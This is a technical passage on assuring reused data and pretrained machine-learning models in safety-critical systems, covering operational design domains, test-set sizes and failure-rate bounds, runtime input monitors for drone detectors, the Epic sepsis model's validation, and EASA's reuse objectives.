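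The value could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, so the successful flights gave no evidence about how the unit would behave on a faster one. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit with it. Other testing was rigorous, and the environmental tests went beyond what Ariane 5 required. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. It also found that the unit's specification did not state the restrictions on its use, and wanted specifications for all mission-critical devices to be required to do so.

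Engineers could have found this limit by reading the code. A neural network's weights contain no line of code that sets such a limit, so a team that reuses one depends more heavily on tests. Running two copies of a pretrained model for safety can fail as the backup did, because both copies will make the same mistake on the same image.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a health-record software supplier, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

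Epic and University of Michigan researchers found different accuracy for Epic's sepsis model largely because they labeled cases differently, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis with little clinical use.

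Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of this version produced AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The first version's AUC at these sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

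| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better at every site. All four sites had trained it on local data, but Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so the study cannot show how much the local training helped. Each hospital still has to test the model for itself, because a threshold chosen at one hospital can miss many cases at another. With Emory's threshold of 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

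In the first hour of a visit, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These cases are a gap in the model's domain, and a hospital that wants warnings in the first hour cannot rely on the AUCs in the table. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

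### Deriving a target from system safety

A team can't tell from a model's AUC or average precision whether the model is safe enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive a target for the model from a safety objective. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are also watching for signs, so the safety assessment treats a missing alert as a minor failure and allows one per 1,000 flight hours.

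Part of that allowance goes to the learned component, which may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The component receives 12 camera images in the time available and confirms a sign if its network detects one in at least six of them. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses it in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the chance of failure is:

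P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, for which the formula gives 0.00005. The target covers only missed signs, and Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

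A network that fails on one in ten images can thus be good enough for this system, but only if its misses are spread out. If it instead misses 30% of images at dusk and 7.8% at other times, and a tenth of taxi operations take place at dusk, the average is still 10%, but the component would fail to confirm about 4% of signs at dusk. Over all operations, it would fail about 19 times as often as the objective allows.

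Pai points out that successive images of one sign are not independent either. In the worst case, glare that hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12. A miss rate of 10% per image would then mean missing 10% of signs, or 500 times the limit. Pai uses the formula only to set requirements and expects developers to verify them on realistic, correlated data. A team should therefore test the model on full sequences of images taken while approaching a sign, as well as on single images.

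### How many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, they support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. One failure in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%.

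Only tests inside the ODD count toward a bound on the model's failure rate there. Suppose a team pools 3,000 test images and the model finds the runway in all of them, but only 300 are inside the ODD. The result supports an upper bound of 1% on the rate of missed runways, rather than the 0.1% suggested by the full 3,000. The 1% bound holds only if the 300 images reflect the distribution in the ODD.

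Running the same image again adds nothing, because a fixed network gives the same answer each time. Neighbouring frames of a video add very little, since they share the runway, the weather, the light and the camera. A common approximation converts *n* frames, in groups of *m*, to an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The correlation *ρ* is 1 if frames from the same video always succeed or fail together, and 0 if their results are no more alike than those of frames from different videos. If a test uses 30 frames from each of ten landings and *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 14%. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to ten, and the bound is 26%. For such small numbers 3/*n* is too high, so the team should solve the equation exactly. When there are no failures, the results contain no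 information about *ρ*, so it is safest to count landings instead of frames.

These bounds make it hard to demonstrate safety by testing alone. To confirm that a model meets Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 operations, a team would need about 15,000 independent operations without a miss.

Measuring the miss rate per image is easier but still takes a lot of data. Pai wants the measured rate to be within 0.012 of the true rate with at least 99.9% probability, and calculates that this takes 26,393 independent images. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number. The calculation makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, so it is pessimistic. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, gives about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and probability.

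### Building the test set and looking for overlap

The team should draw its main test set at random from the conditions in the ODD, in the specified proportions, so that the bounds apply. It also needs to keep the set away from everyone who adapts the model.

Recording the test images after the model's release is the best protection against overlap with undisclosed pretraining data, because the data cannot contain those exact images. It may still contain other images of the same places. A new video of a landing at a major airport shows a runway that probably appears in many older videos, so the team should include airports that people rarely film.

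If the team has to use older public images, it can match them with new ones by altitude, lighting and other conditions, and compare the model's scores on the two groups. A much higher score on the old images suggests that the model trained on some of them, although the groups may differ in some other way. Similar scores do not rule this out, since training on an image may do little to improve the model's score on it.

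The test images should also pass through the same processing and hardware that will be used in service. In the Ariane 5 simulations, engineers used software models instead of the real inertial units, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the failure. Developers often shrink or convert a network to run it on an aircraft's computer. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA recommend repeating the performance tests afterwards.

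### Testing by condition and by pairs

Agogino and colleagues describe a network that steered a simulated aircraft along the centreline of a runway. The network had learned only from images taken at nine in the morning. A run counted as a success if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the line, and performance dropped sharply after about two in the afternoon, when the light and shadows changed. A team that knew nothing about the training data could have found this weakness by testing at different hours, but would have missed it by testing only before noon.

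Each condition needs enough images of its own. If a team spreads 300 independent images evenly over six conditions and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for the whole set but about 6% for each condition.

Some weaknesses appear only when two conditions occur together. In an invented test of the drone's person detector, the failures are concentrated in high flights at dusk:

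| | Below 10 metres | 10 to 20 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 8 missed of 400 | 4 missed of 190 |
| Dusk | 4 missed of 190 | 8 missed of 20 |

The detector misses 40% of people at dusk from above 10 metres, but only 5.7% of all people at dusk and 5.7% of all people from above 10 metres. Agogino and colleagues found a similar interaction between continuous variables in the taxiing system. The starting positions and headings from which the aircraft stayed within 40 feet did not form a rectangle, so separate limits on position and heading could not describe them.

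The team can test every pair of ODD parameters by reusing the 375 pairwise cells from the coverage count. Putting 50 images in each cell would take at least 1,250 images, and more if some combinations are hard to record. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and says tests should instead cover all the essential scenarios in the design.

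Random tests also become inefficient once a model is good, because the model passes most of them. Agogino and colleagues recommend adding tests of extreme and unusual cases, and describe two tools that look for such cases in simulation. One builds a statistical model of the results so far and picks the next test that would be most informative. The other varies the environment to provoke failures. These searches are good at finding weaknesses, though they can miss some. The team must leave their results out of the failure rate, because the tests no longer follow the distribution of conditions in the ODD.

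### At the boundary and just beyond it

The drone's low-altitude detector has a ceiling of 20 metres, so the team should test it at 19 and 20 metres, and then at 21, 23 and 25. The tests at 19 and 20 metres count as evidence for the ODD, and they matter because a random test set may contain few images from the edge of the ODD.

The tests above 20 metres also show how altimeter errors would affect detection. If the altimeter can be wrong by a metre, the drone will sometimes use the detector at 21 metres while its altitude reads 20. This is tolerable if the detector finds 90% of people at 20 metres and 88% at 21. If it finds only 40% at 21, the team needs a lower ceiling or a better altimeter. The same tests can show whether the detector's confidence falls with its accuracy, and so whether a monitor could use low confidence as a warning.

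To extend the ODD to include 25 metres, the team would have to revise its definition and test the added range as thoroughly as the rest, even with good results at that distance.

### Stability under small changes

Agogino and colleagues define a model as robust if it keeps behaving as intended when its input changes within set limits. They varied the brightness and contrast of the taxiing images and mapped how sensitive the network was to each combination. A team can do the same with blur, noise, compression or a shift of a few pixels. It should base the size of each change on the real equipment, for example on the largest exposure error its camera makes.

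If a small change to an image makes a detection disappear, the original detection was fragile, and the team should look for similar images in the test set. A stable result is weaker evidence, because a detector that misses a person in every version of an image is also stable. Artificial changes may also differ from real ones. For example, darkening a noon photograph doesn't produce the long shadows of dusk.

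Formal verification can prove that a network's answer stays the same for every change to an image up to a certain size. It requires access to the weights, and Agogino and colleagues caution that the size and complexity of large networks limit its use. A proof for one image also doesn't cover changes to other images.

### Which image features drive a detection

A model can pass all these tests by relying on something that happens to be present in every test image. Testers can look for this by covering part of an image with a plain rectangle, recording how much the output changes, and repeating this with the rectangle in other places to map the areas that affect the output. For the taxiing network, Agogino and colleagues found sensitive areas along the runway towards the horizon, as they expected, but also one near the aircraft's own front wheel. A team would need to know that before moving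 the camera or using the network on an aircraft with a different nose.

Such maps can also expose a shortcut that a model has learned. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, describes a small classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A map for one misclassified husky highlighted the snow around the dog.

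Some popular methods of making these maps are unreliable. Cima and colleagues cite experiments that compared the maps for a trained network with those for a network with random weights. These methods produced similar maps for both, so a map could look convincing without containing information about what the network had learned. Even a reliable map shows only where the important pixels are. In one of the report's examples, the maps for "husky" and "flute" on the same photograph of a dog look much alike.

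The team should therefore use a map to form hypotheses, then test them. If the map suggests that a runway detector relies on the grass beside the runway, the team can collect images of desert runways to measure misses, and images of grass without runways to measure false alarms.

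## Deciding what to keep, restrict or leave out

By this stage the team knows which reused records lie inside the ODD, which lie outside it and which it cannot place. It has also measured how each source or pretrained model affects performance. It rarely has to accept or reject a whole source, because most sources contain several kinds of record, and a record unsuitable for one purpose may be useful for another.

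### Leaving records out

Leaving data out is the simplest choice and the easiest to defend. Kaakai and colleagues require developers to keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of a model's training data, because these fall outside the intended function and the model could learn responses that conflict with that function. Exclusion is clearly right for records with wrong values that nobody can correct.

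The case for excluding outliers is weaker. EASA lets developers keep, cap or remove them, depending on the effect on the data quality requirements, and lists the mistaken removal of supposed outliers as a source of error. For example, a team that deletes unusually dark images as camera faults may delete valid images from dusk flights. Capping, which replaces an extreme value with a limit, is a bad idea for most ODD parameters because the recorded value then no longer matches the data. If a recorded altitude is changed from 25 metres to 20, the people in the image are still the size they appear from 25 metres.

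### Training on data from outside the ODD

A team may have good reason to train on some of these outliers. For example, the drone's low-altitude detector has a ceiling of 20 metres, but training it on images from 20 to 25 metres prepares it for altimeter errors.

Kaakai and colleagues let a model's ODD extend beyond the operational domain for robustness. Under their rules, a team that wants to train on images from 25 metres has to extend the model's ODD from 20 to 25 metres and show that the model works there. A looser approach leaves the ODD at 20 metres and declares a separate, wider training domain. The team then only has to show that the extra images don't make the model worse inside the ODD. EASA's option of keeping outliers seems to allow the looser approach, but an assessor may prefer the stricter rule, so the team should settle which one applies before training.

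Under either approach, images from outside the ODD can help in training but must stay out of the in-domain test set, where they would distort the result. However, EASA asks developers to include out-of-distribution test cases when they verify robustness, and the team should report those results separately.

Images further from the ODD, or that follow different labelling rules, may still be suitable for pretraining. Many pretraining methods use no labels, so conflicting labels do no harm at that stage. The team's own data then determine the labels and proportions in the last round of training. Restricting data to pretraining reduces their influence but does not remove it, because biases can survive fine-tuning, so the team still has to compare models with and without the extra pretraining.

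### Reweighting

Sometimes the records are inside the ODD but in the wrong proportions. The team can correct this by making some records count more than others in training. If condition *c* makes up a share *p*꜀ of the ODD and *q*꜀ of the training data, each of its records gets the weight *w*꜀ = *p*꜀/*q*꜀. The weighted error on the training data then has the ODD's proportions:

Σ *q*꜀ *w*꜀ *R*꜀(*h*) = Σ *p*꜀ *R*꜀(*h*)

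Here *R*꜀(*h*) is the error of model *h* under condition *c*. In an invented example, the ODD specifies 80% day and 20% dusk, and the pool has 9,500 day images and 500 dusk images. Each day image gets a weight of 0.84 and each dusk image a weight of 4.

Unequal weights make a dataset less informative about the average error. A common measure of its effective size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which gives about 6,800 for these 10,000 images. A more serious problem is that the dataset still has only 500 dusk images. If they come from three flights, the weights also quadruple the influence of anything peculiar to those flights. If there were no dusk images at all, calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and no choice of weights could make up for the missing data.

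Reweighting may also have little effect on a large network that already gets almost every training image right, because there is little error left to reweight. Even when it works, it can reduce performance. Wang and Russakovsky more than halved a bias by reweighting face images, but the AUC fell slightly.

### Teaching the system to recognise outside conditions

Records from well outside the ODD can serve as examples of inputs the system should refuse. In a method called outlier exposure, developers train a model to be accurate on inside images and uncertain on outside ones. Training minimises the sum:

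*L* = *L*ᵢₙ + *αL*ₒᵤₜ

*L*ᵢₙ is the usual error on inside images, *L*ₒᵤₜ grows with the model's confidence on outside images, and *α* sets the balance between them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested the method on ResNet-18 with *α* = 0.5. The network became better at detecting most new kinds of object but performed significantly worse on familiar objects under changed conditions. A drone team using this method could get a detector that correctly refuses more images but finds fewer people in light rain.

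The choice of outside examples also matters. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found that outlier exposure helped greatly when the outside images used in training closely resembled those in the test. Hodge and colleagues warn that models trained this way may still do poorly on outside conditions missing from training. For the drone, aerial photographs from 40 metres would be better examples than photographs of kitchens, but they would not prepare it for a dirty lens.

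Researchers disagree about which inputs a system should reject. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), some researchers want models to handle every change in appearance and detectors to flag only new kinds of object. The paper argues that some changes in appearance put an input beyond the model's scope, but concedes that no boundary applies universally. In a safety-critical system, the ODD sets the boundary for that system, at least for the parameters it lists.

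A team therefore has to decide how to use each group of images from outside the operational design domain. Training one model to be both confident and uncertain when detecting people at 22 metres would be contradictory. The team could use images from 20 to 25 metres for robustness and only those from above 25 metres as out-of-domain examples. It could also train a separate monitor, which would separate the two tasks but add a second component to assure.

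Outside records can also correct a domain built from recorded conditions, as in the method of Christensen and colleagues. They tested the correction on invented domains in 72 configurations. It wrongly excluded at most 5.0% of the valid points that the method had previously accepted. Precision, the share of accepted points that were inside the domain, rose by up to 0.090.

### Changing the ODD or rejecting the model

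If part of the ODD has no usable data, the team can narrow the ODD or collect the data. Hodge and colleagues report that safety engineers currently respond to weak coverage by refining the requirements or narrowing the ODD. Narrowing the ODD is quick, but some other part of the system then has to handle the excluded conditions, as when the LARD team restricted its ODD to clear daylight. EASA therefore wants developers to send such changes back to the system's engineers and the safety assessment.

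Several narrow models can sometimes together cover conditions that no single one covers. In the switching method of Torens and colleagues, the system lists the states the aircraft could reach in the next step, then activates enough models that each of those states falls within the ODD of at least one active model. The method avoids retraining, but it assumes that models switch on instantly, and it cannot help in a state that no model's ODD covers.

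Collecting data, for the existing ODD or a wider one, takes longer but is the better choice when the product must work in the condition. The team has to collect test data as well as training data. It should reject a pretrained model if the model fails in a condition the product needs and further training doesn't fix the problem, or if the team cannot get enough in-domain test data to find out. The team should set the pass mark before testing, because a poor result is easy to excuse after months of fine-tuning.

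### Choosing between the options

| Finding | Usual choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values or labels that nobody can correct | Exclude | May remove rare conditions |
| Just outside the ODD | Train on them deliberately | May worsen results inside the ODD |
| Far outside the ODD | Pretraining, or examples for a monitor | Biases can survive, and the monitor may miss other outside conditions |
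| Membership unknown | Pretraining only | No contribution to coverage or test evidence |
| Inside the ODD, wrong proportions | Reweight | A few records may have too much influence |
| No usable data for part of the ODD | Narrow the ODD or collect data | Less use of the system, or delay |
| Model fails in a condition the product needs | Retrain, then reject if it still fails | Loss of the work already done |

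In an invented example, the ODD of the drone's detector covers 0 to 20 metres, by day and at dusk, in dry weather. The team has 2,000 daytime training images, half of them from below 10 metres, and a separate test set. A rescue service offers 8,000 images from its exercises, all taken in dry weather.

| Images | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | Day, 10 to 20 metres | Fine-tuning, reweighted |
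| 300 | Dusk, 10 to 20 metres | Store for later |
| 1,500 | Day, above 20 and up to 25 metres | Fine-tuning, if results inside the ODD do not fall |
| 2,600 | Day, above 25 and up to 60 metres | Examples for a separate monitor |
| 900 | Altitude missing | Pretraining only |
| 300 | People under rescue blankets left unlabelled | Exclude until relabelled |

The team has no dusk images from below 10 metres and proposes to exclude only that combination from the ODD. The system's engineers object that a drone flying at dusk also has to land at dusk. They agree to remove dusk from the ODD until the team has recorded low flights at dusk, so the 300 dusk images are now outside the ODD.

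The ODD specifies equal shares above and below 10 metres. With the 2,400 borrowed images, the team has 3,400 from the upper half and 1,000 from the lower half, and weights them 0.65 and 2.2. The formula gives the 1,500 images from above 20 metres a weight of zero because they have no share in the ODD, so the team has to choose their weight by experiment instead.

The 2,400 images raise the share of people found between 10 and 20 metres from 81% to 90%, with no change below 10 metres. Adding the 1,500 images taken from higher up makes no measurable difference inside the ODD, but in separate tests at 21 metres it raises the share of people found from 79% to 87%, so the team keeps them.

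An assessor would need a record detailed enough to repeat these decisions. EASA asks for traceability from the final datasets back to the source data, including the intermediate versions.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Domain | Detector ODD, version 2: 0 to 20 metres, day, dry |
| Source | Rescue service, 41 flights, original files kept with checksums |
| Membership | 2,400 inside, 4,400 outside, 900 unknown, 300 with rejected labels |
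| Processing | Images reduced to the resolution of the drone's camera, with the script and its version |
| Use | The decision for each group, with weights and training stage |
| Effect | Results with and without each group, by altitude, over four training runs |
| Test evidence | The team's own later flights only, with no rescue images |
| Assumption | Differences between the two cameras do not affect detection after resizing |
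| Review | When the ceiling, camera or lighting limits change, or alerts exceed an agreed rate |
| Approval | Names and date, including the system engineer who accepted the narrower ODD |

### Monitors calibrated on pooled data

In operation, a monitor checks whether inputs are still suitable for the model. EASA expects it to check the range and distribution of the inputs. Developers often set the distribution limits from the training data, which causes a problem if those data include images from outside the ODD.

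Suppose a monitor measures the share of an image's pixels that lie on an edge, which falls when the image is blurred. It rejects any image whose share is below the 1st percentile of its calibration images. In the team's own images, the share is always at least 0.10. The team then pools them with blurrier images from another camera, which make up a tenth of the pool and have shares spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.05. The cut-off falls from about 0.10 to 0.023. If the drone's lens gets dirty and the share drops to 0.04, the monitor will accept the image.

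The detector might handle that image, since it was trained on blurry ones, but the team has no in-domain test result to support this. Similarly, a monitor may accept altitudes above the ODD's limit if the pool contains images taken at those altitudes.

The team should therefore check declared parameters against the written ODD, whatever the training data contain. It should calibrate checks on image properties with held-out images from inside the ODD, taken with the system's own camera. It may still want a check against the full training data, because an input inside the ODD can still be unlike anything the model was trained on. Failing that check should be an additional reason to reject an input, but passing it should never override an ODD limit.

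### Flight tests of an ODD monitor

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the German Aerospace Center's test of such a monitor in October 2022. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi and searched its landing area for people, with mannequins in their place. The detector's training data combined HERIDAL, a database of aerial images, with images from the centre's earlier flights.

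The drone's operational domain allowed altitudes up to 100 metres, speeds up to 15 metres per second and camera angles up to 45° either way. The detector's ODD covered only altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles up to 10° either way. The researchers chose these limits from the available training data and their own judgement. The monitor also checked the drone's position against four overlapping areas of the airfield.

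Even the altitude check required a conversion, because the drone's satellite navigation gave height relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's surface. The monitor had to subtract the terrain height given by a map to get the height above ground.

Six of the twelve flights broke at least one limit on altitude, speed or camera angle, such as by using an altitude of 80 metres or a camera tilt of 45°. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 mannequins. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of their combined area.

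| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly separated the conditions in which the detector worked well from those in which it did not. However, the size of the improvement depends on the flight plan, because more flights at 80 metres would probably have lowered the overall figures further. The detector still missed 13% of the mannequins inside its ODD, so staying inside the ODD was not enough to make a landing safe. All the flights took place at one airfield, and the researchers had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot.

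For the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Altitude, speed and camera angle were all within the limits, so only a check on the images could reveal the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) barely differed from those of normal images, but the edge measure separated the two clearly. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 in the normal images used for comparison. Three layers of tape is a severe fault, though, and a smear on the lens would be harder to detect.

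The monitor's statistical cut-offs came from the training images, so they depended on which images the researchers had pooled. In the design by Torens and colleagues, the system discards the detector's output when the monitor raises an alert, and a human pilot takes over. They say a stricter cut-off should improve the detector's accuracy on the remaining images, but makes its output available less often.

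### Reopening the decision

An alert needs an immediate response, such as handing control to the pilot, and later an investigation. Hodge and colleagues say that after a lasting shift in the data, developers should return to the specification stage, where they may have to update the ODD and the safety case as well as retrain the model. Such shifts can be sudden, such as when the lights fail in a warehouse, or slow, such as when crops grow around a farm robot.

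The cause of the alerts determines which reuse decision to reopen. If the drone often flies at 22 metres, the altitude ceiling may be wrong, and the team may need records it excluded for altitude. This is why Kaakai and colleagues want developers to keep analysing outliers in service. If alerts begin after a camera replacement, the team has to recheck its assumption that camera differences don't matter. If the team finds that the ODD is missing a parameter, it has to add the parameter and check every reused record again. Records without a value for that parameter are then classed as unknown.

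Some failures cause no alert because the monitor classifies the input as normal. To find these failures, the team should also label a random sample of the images that the monitor accepted in service and check for people the model missed. If the team kept only the images that caused alerts, it would learn nothing about these failures, and retraining on those images alone would distort the proportions of the training data.

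The domain can also change because the business changes. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* distinguishes expanding a small ODD over time, moving to a new region, and transferring a system to another field, such as from warehouses to public roads. It proposes linking each element of the environment to the safety documents that depend on it, so that a program can find what a change affects. Fraunhofer IESE offers this as a service and gives no figures for the work saved. A team could extend the links to its reuse records, so that changing the altitude limit would flag every decision that relied on that limit.

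In the rescue example, suppose the operator wants to raise the ceiling from 20 metres to 25. The 1,500 images from that range would now lie inside the ODD and count towards coverage, but the team could not test on them because it has already trained the model on them. The team trained the monitor to flag images from above 25 metres, so there would no longer be a margin between the ODD and the monitor's examples of images outside it. The team would need new test flights up to 25 metres, and training images from slightly higher to allow for altimeter error. If it then changed the model in response to the test results, it might need another test set, since EASA warns that such a change can invalidate the old one.

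## What aviation, automotive and medical rules ask of reuse

An assessor will compare a team's reuse record with the rules of its industry. In aviation, a section of the second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* covers the reuse of suppliers' models, fine-tuned models and a developer's own approved models. Following this guidance does not guarantee approval, but EASA can refer to the paper's objectives in a certification project while it works on binding rules.

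### Moving an approved function to another airport

Under Objective RU-01, developers should assess the impact of reusing a trained model before they put it into an ML constituent. In a hypothetical example, a company has approval for a camera-based landing function at airport A and wants to use it at airport B. Airport B lacks the radio landing aid that pilots can fall back on at A. It also has a narrower runway, a steeper approach and winter snow, which A never gets.

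| What RU-01 asks the company to assess | Finding for airport B |
|---|---|
| Is the model's intended behaviour compatible? | Yes, it has to find one runway at both airports |
| Are the ODDs compatible? | No, because of the runway, approach angle and snow |
| Does the performance meet the new requirements? | Unknown: B allows one missed runway in 1,000 approaches, and A allows one in 100 |
| Is the technical documentation adequate? | Only for the old development level |
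| Are there licensing or legal restrictions? | None |
| What development level does the function need? | Level C instead of level D |

The development level determines how much evidence developers need. It runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. Missing a runway is more serious without a radio aid, so the level is higher at airport B. EASA lets developers reuse earlier records that already satisfy the new level, and suggests reverse engineering to produce missing ones. Reverse engineering cannot recover a list of the images used to train a model, though it may recover the model's architecture from its files.

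The performance requirement also needs new evidence. At airport A, 300 independent landings without a missed runway were enough to support the limit of one in 100. Supporting the limit at B takes about 3,000 such landings, and those at A do not count because they were on a different runway.

The narrower runway is a problem mainly at long range. With LARD's 60° camera, A's 45-metre runway is about 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres, while B's 30-metre runway is about 4. The company could activate the function at 4,000 metres instead, where B's runway looks as wide as A's does at 6,000, but the system would then provide guidance for a shorter time.

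### What carries over after a change

EASA lists which learning assurance objectives apply again after each of four kinds of change. For the remaining objectives, developers can rely on records from the earlier approval. The table below groups the objectives by the work they involve.

| Work | New site | New task | New training software | New computer in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Check the limits | Check the limits and parameters | Earlier records | Earlier records |
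| Data quality requirements | Earlier records | Again | Earlier records | Earlier records |
| Data collection, labelling and verification | Again | Again | Earlier records | Earlier records |
| Model architecture and training requirements | Earlier records | Again | Again | Earlier records |
| Training results and tests of the trained model | Again | Again | Again | Earlier records |
| Tests of the model as it runs in service | Again | Again | Again | Again |
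| Objectives that earlier records can satisfy, out of 55 | 12 | 0 | 17 | 30 |

The last row counts the entries in EASA's table, which lists labelled and unlabelled data separately. Every change requires a few final checks that the verification is complete.

The 12 objectives that carry over to a new airport mostly concern requirements and design. The company has to repeat most of the data work and testing, which probably cost more originally. It can keep the existing weights, but it must show that the training and test evidence holds for the new ODD.

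Even moving a network to a new computer requires tests, because the same network can behave slightly differently on different hardware. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who compare the European and American approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, say that certification does not automatically carry over to a new platform.

EASA's assumption that a new site adds no ODD parameters holds for the runway width and approach angle in the example, but not for the snow. The ODD for A did not include ground cover, so if the company carried over its data quality requirements, it would have no requirement for images with snow. The company should handle snow as EASA handles new parameters in a change of task, by writing data quality requirements for it and validating them.

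A change in the limits can also affect the data quality requirements. Suppose one requirement is for 500 images in each band of approach angles. Its wording can stay the same after the change, but the company now needs images at angles that no aircraft flew at A.

If the company retrains the model on images from B, the model's behaviour at A may also change. The company can test the new model at both airports or keep a separate version for each. With two versions, it has to make sure that every aircraft uses the right one, which is one reason EASA wants developers to take care over change control.

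### Models from a supplier

A company that reuses its own model has the original training records, but one that buys a model may have only the supplier's documentation. EASA divides off-the-shelf models into two categories. The developer has to convert a category 1 model into the version that will run in service, called the inference model. A category 2 model already includes an inference model, for example as a software library, that the supplier has verified on a particular computer.

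For both categories, objective RU-02 requires a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the constituent's requirements and architecture. Objective RU-03 requires the developer to analyse the functions it will not use and prepare to deactivate them. The developer also has to take the supplier's stated operating conditions into account when defining the constituent's ODD. If those conditions exclude dusk, for example, the developer has to resolve the conflict before claiming dusk as part of the ODD.

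EASA's data objectives for off-the-shelf models apply only to the test set, so developers don't have to show that a supplier's training images lie inside their ODD. They must still collect, label and verify test data for that ODD.

The training objectives are harder to satisfy. They include requirements for the training software, the results of training and their reproducibility. EASA lets developers use the supplier's documentation as evidence, but if it is insufficient, developers must meet the objectives themselves. They could calculate a bound on the model's error from their own tests, but they would need to be able to run the supplier's training process to show that it gives similar results each time.

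The rules for fine-tuning are stricter in one respect, because all the training objectives apply and EASA does not offer the same general credit for supplier documentation. RU-02 and RU-03 apply to the starting model. The data objectives apply to the data sets used in "the rest of the learning assurance phases", which suggests the fine-tuning and test data rather than the original pretraining collection. This reading is sensible, but the text doesn't say so explicitly, so a team should agree on it with the authority before training.

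A team that uses a bought model unchanged can satisfy some training objectives with the supplier's documents, but a team that fine-tunes the same model for its own ODD has to satisfy them for the new training. This difference makes some sense, since the second team controls the last round of training. But its model also depends on an earlier round that the team may know little about, and EASA asks only for "specific attention" to the starting model's versions, documentation and quality assurance.

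### The rules EASA is preparing

EASA's first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, are dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

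EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base its planned rules on Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper*. The reuse objectives in Issue 02 are therefore the best guide for a project that has to start now, although EASA could still change or drop them in the final rules.

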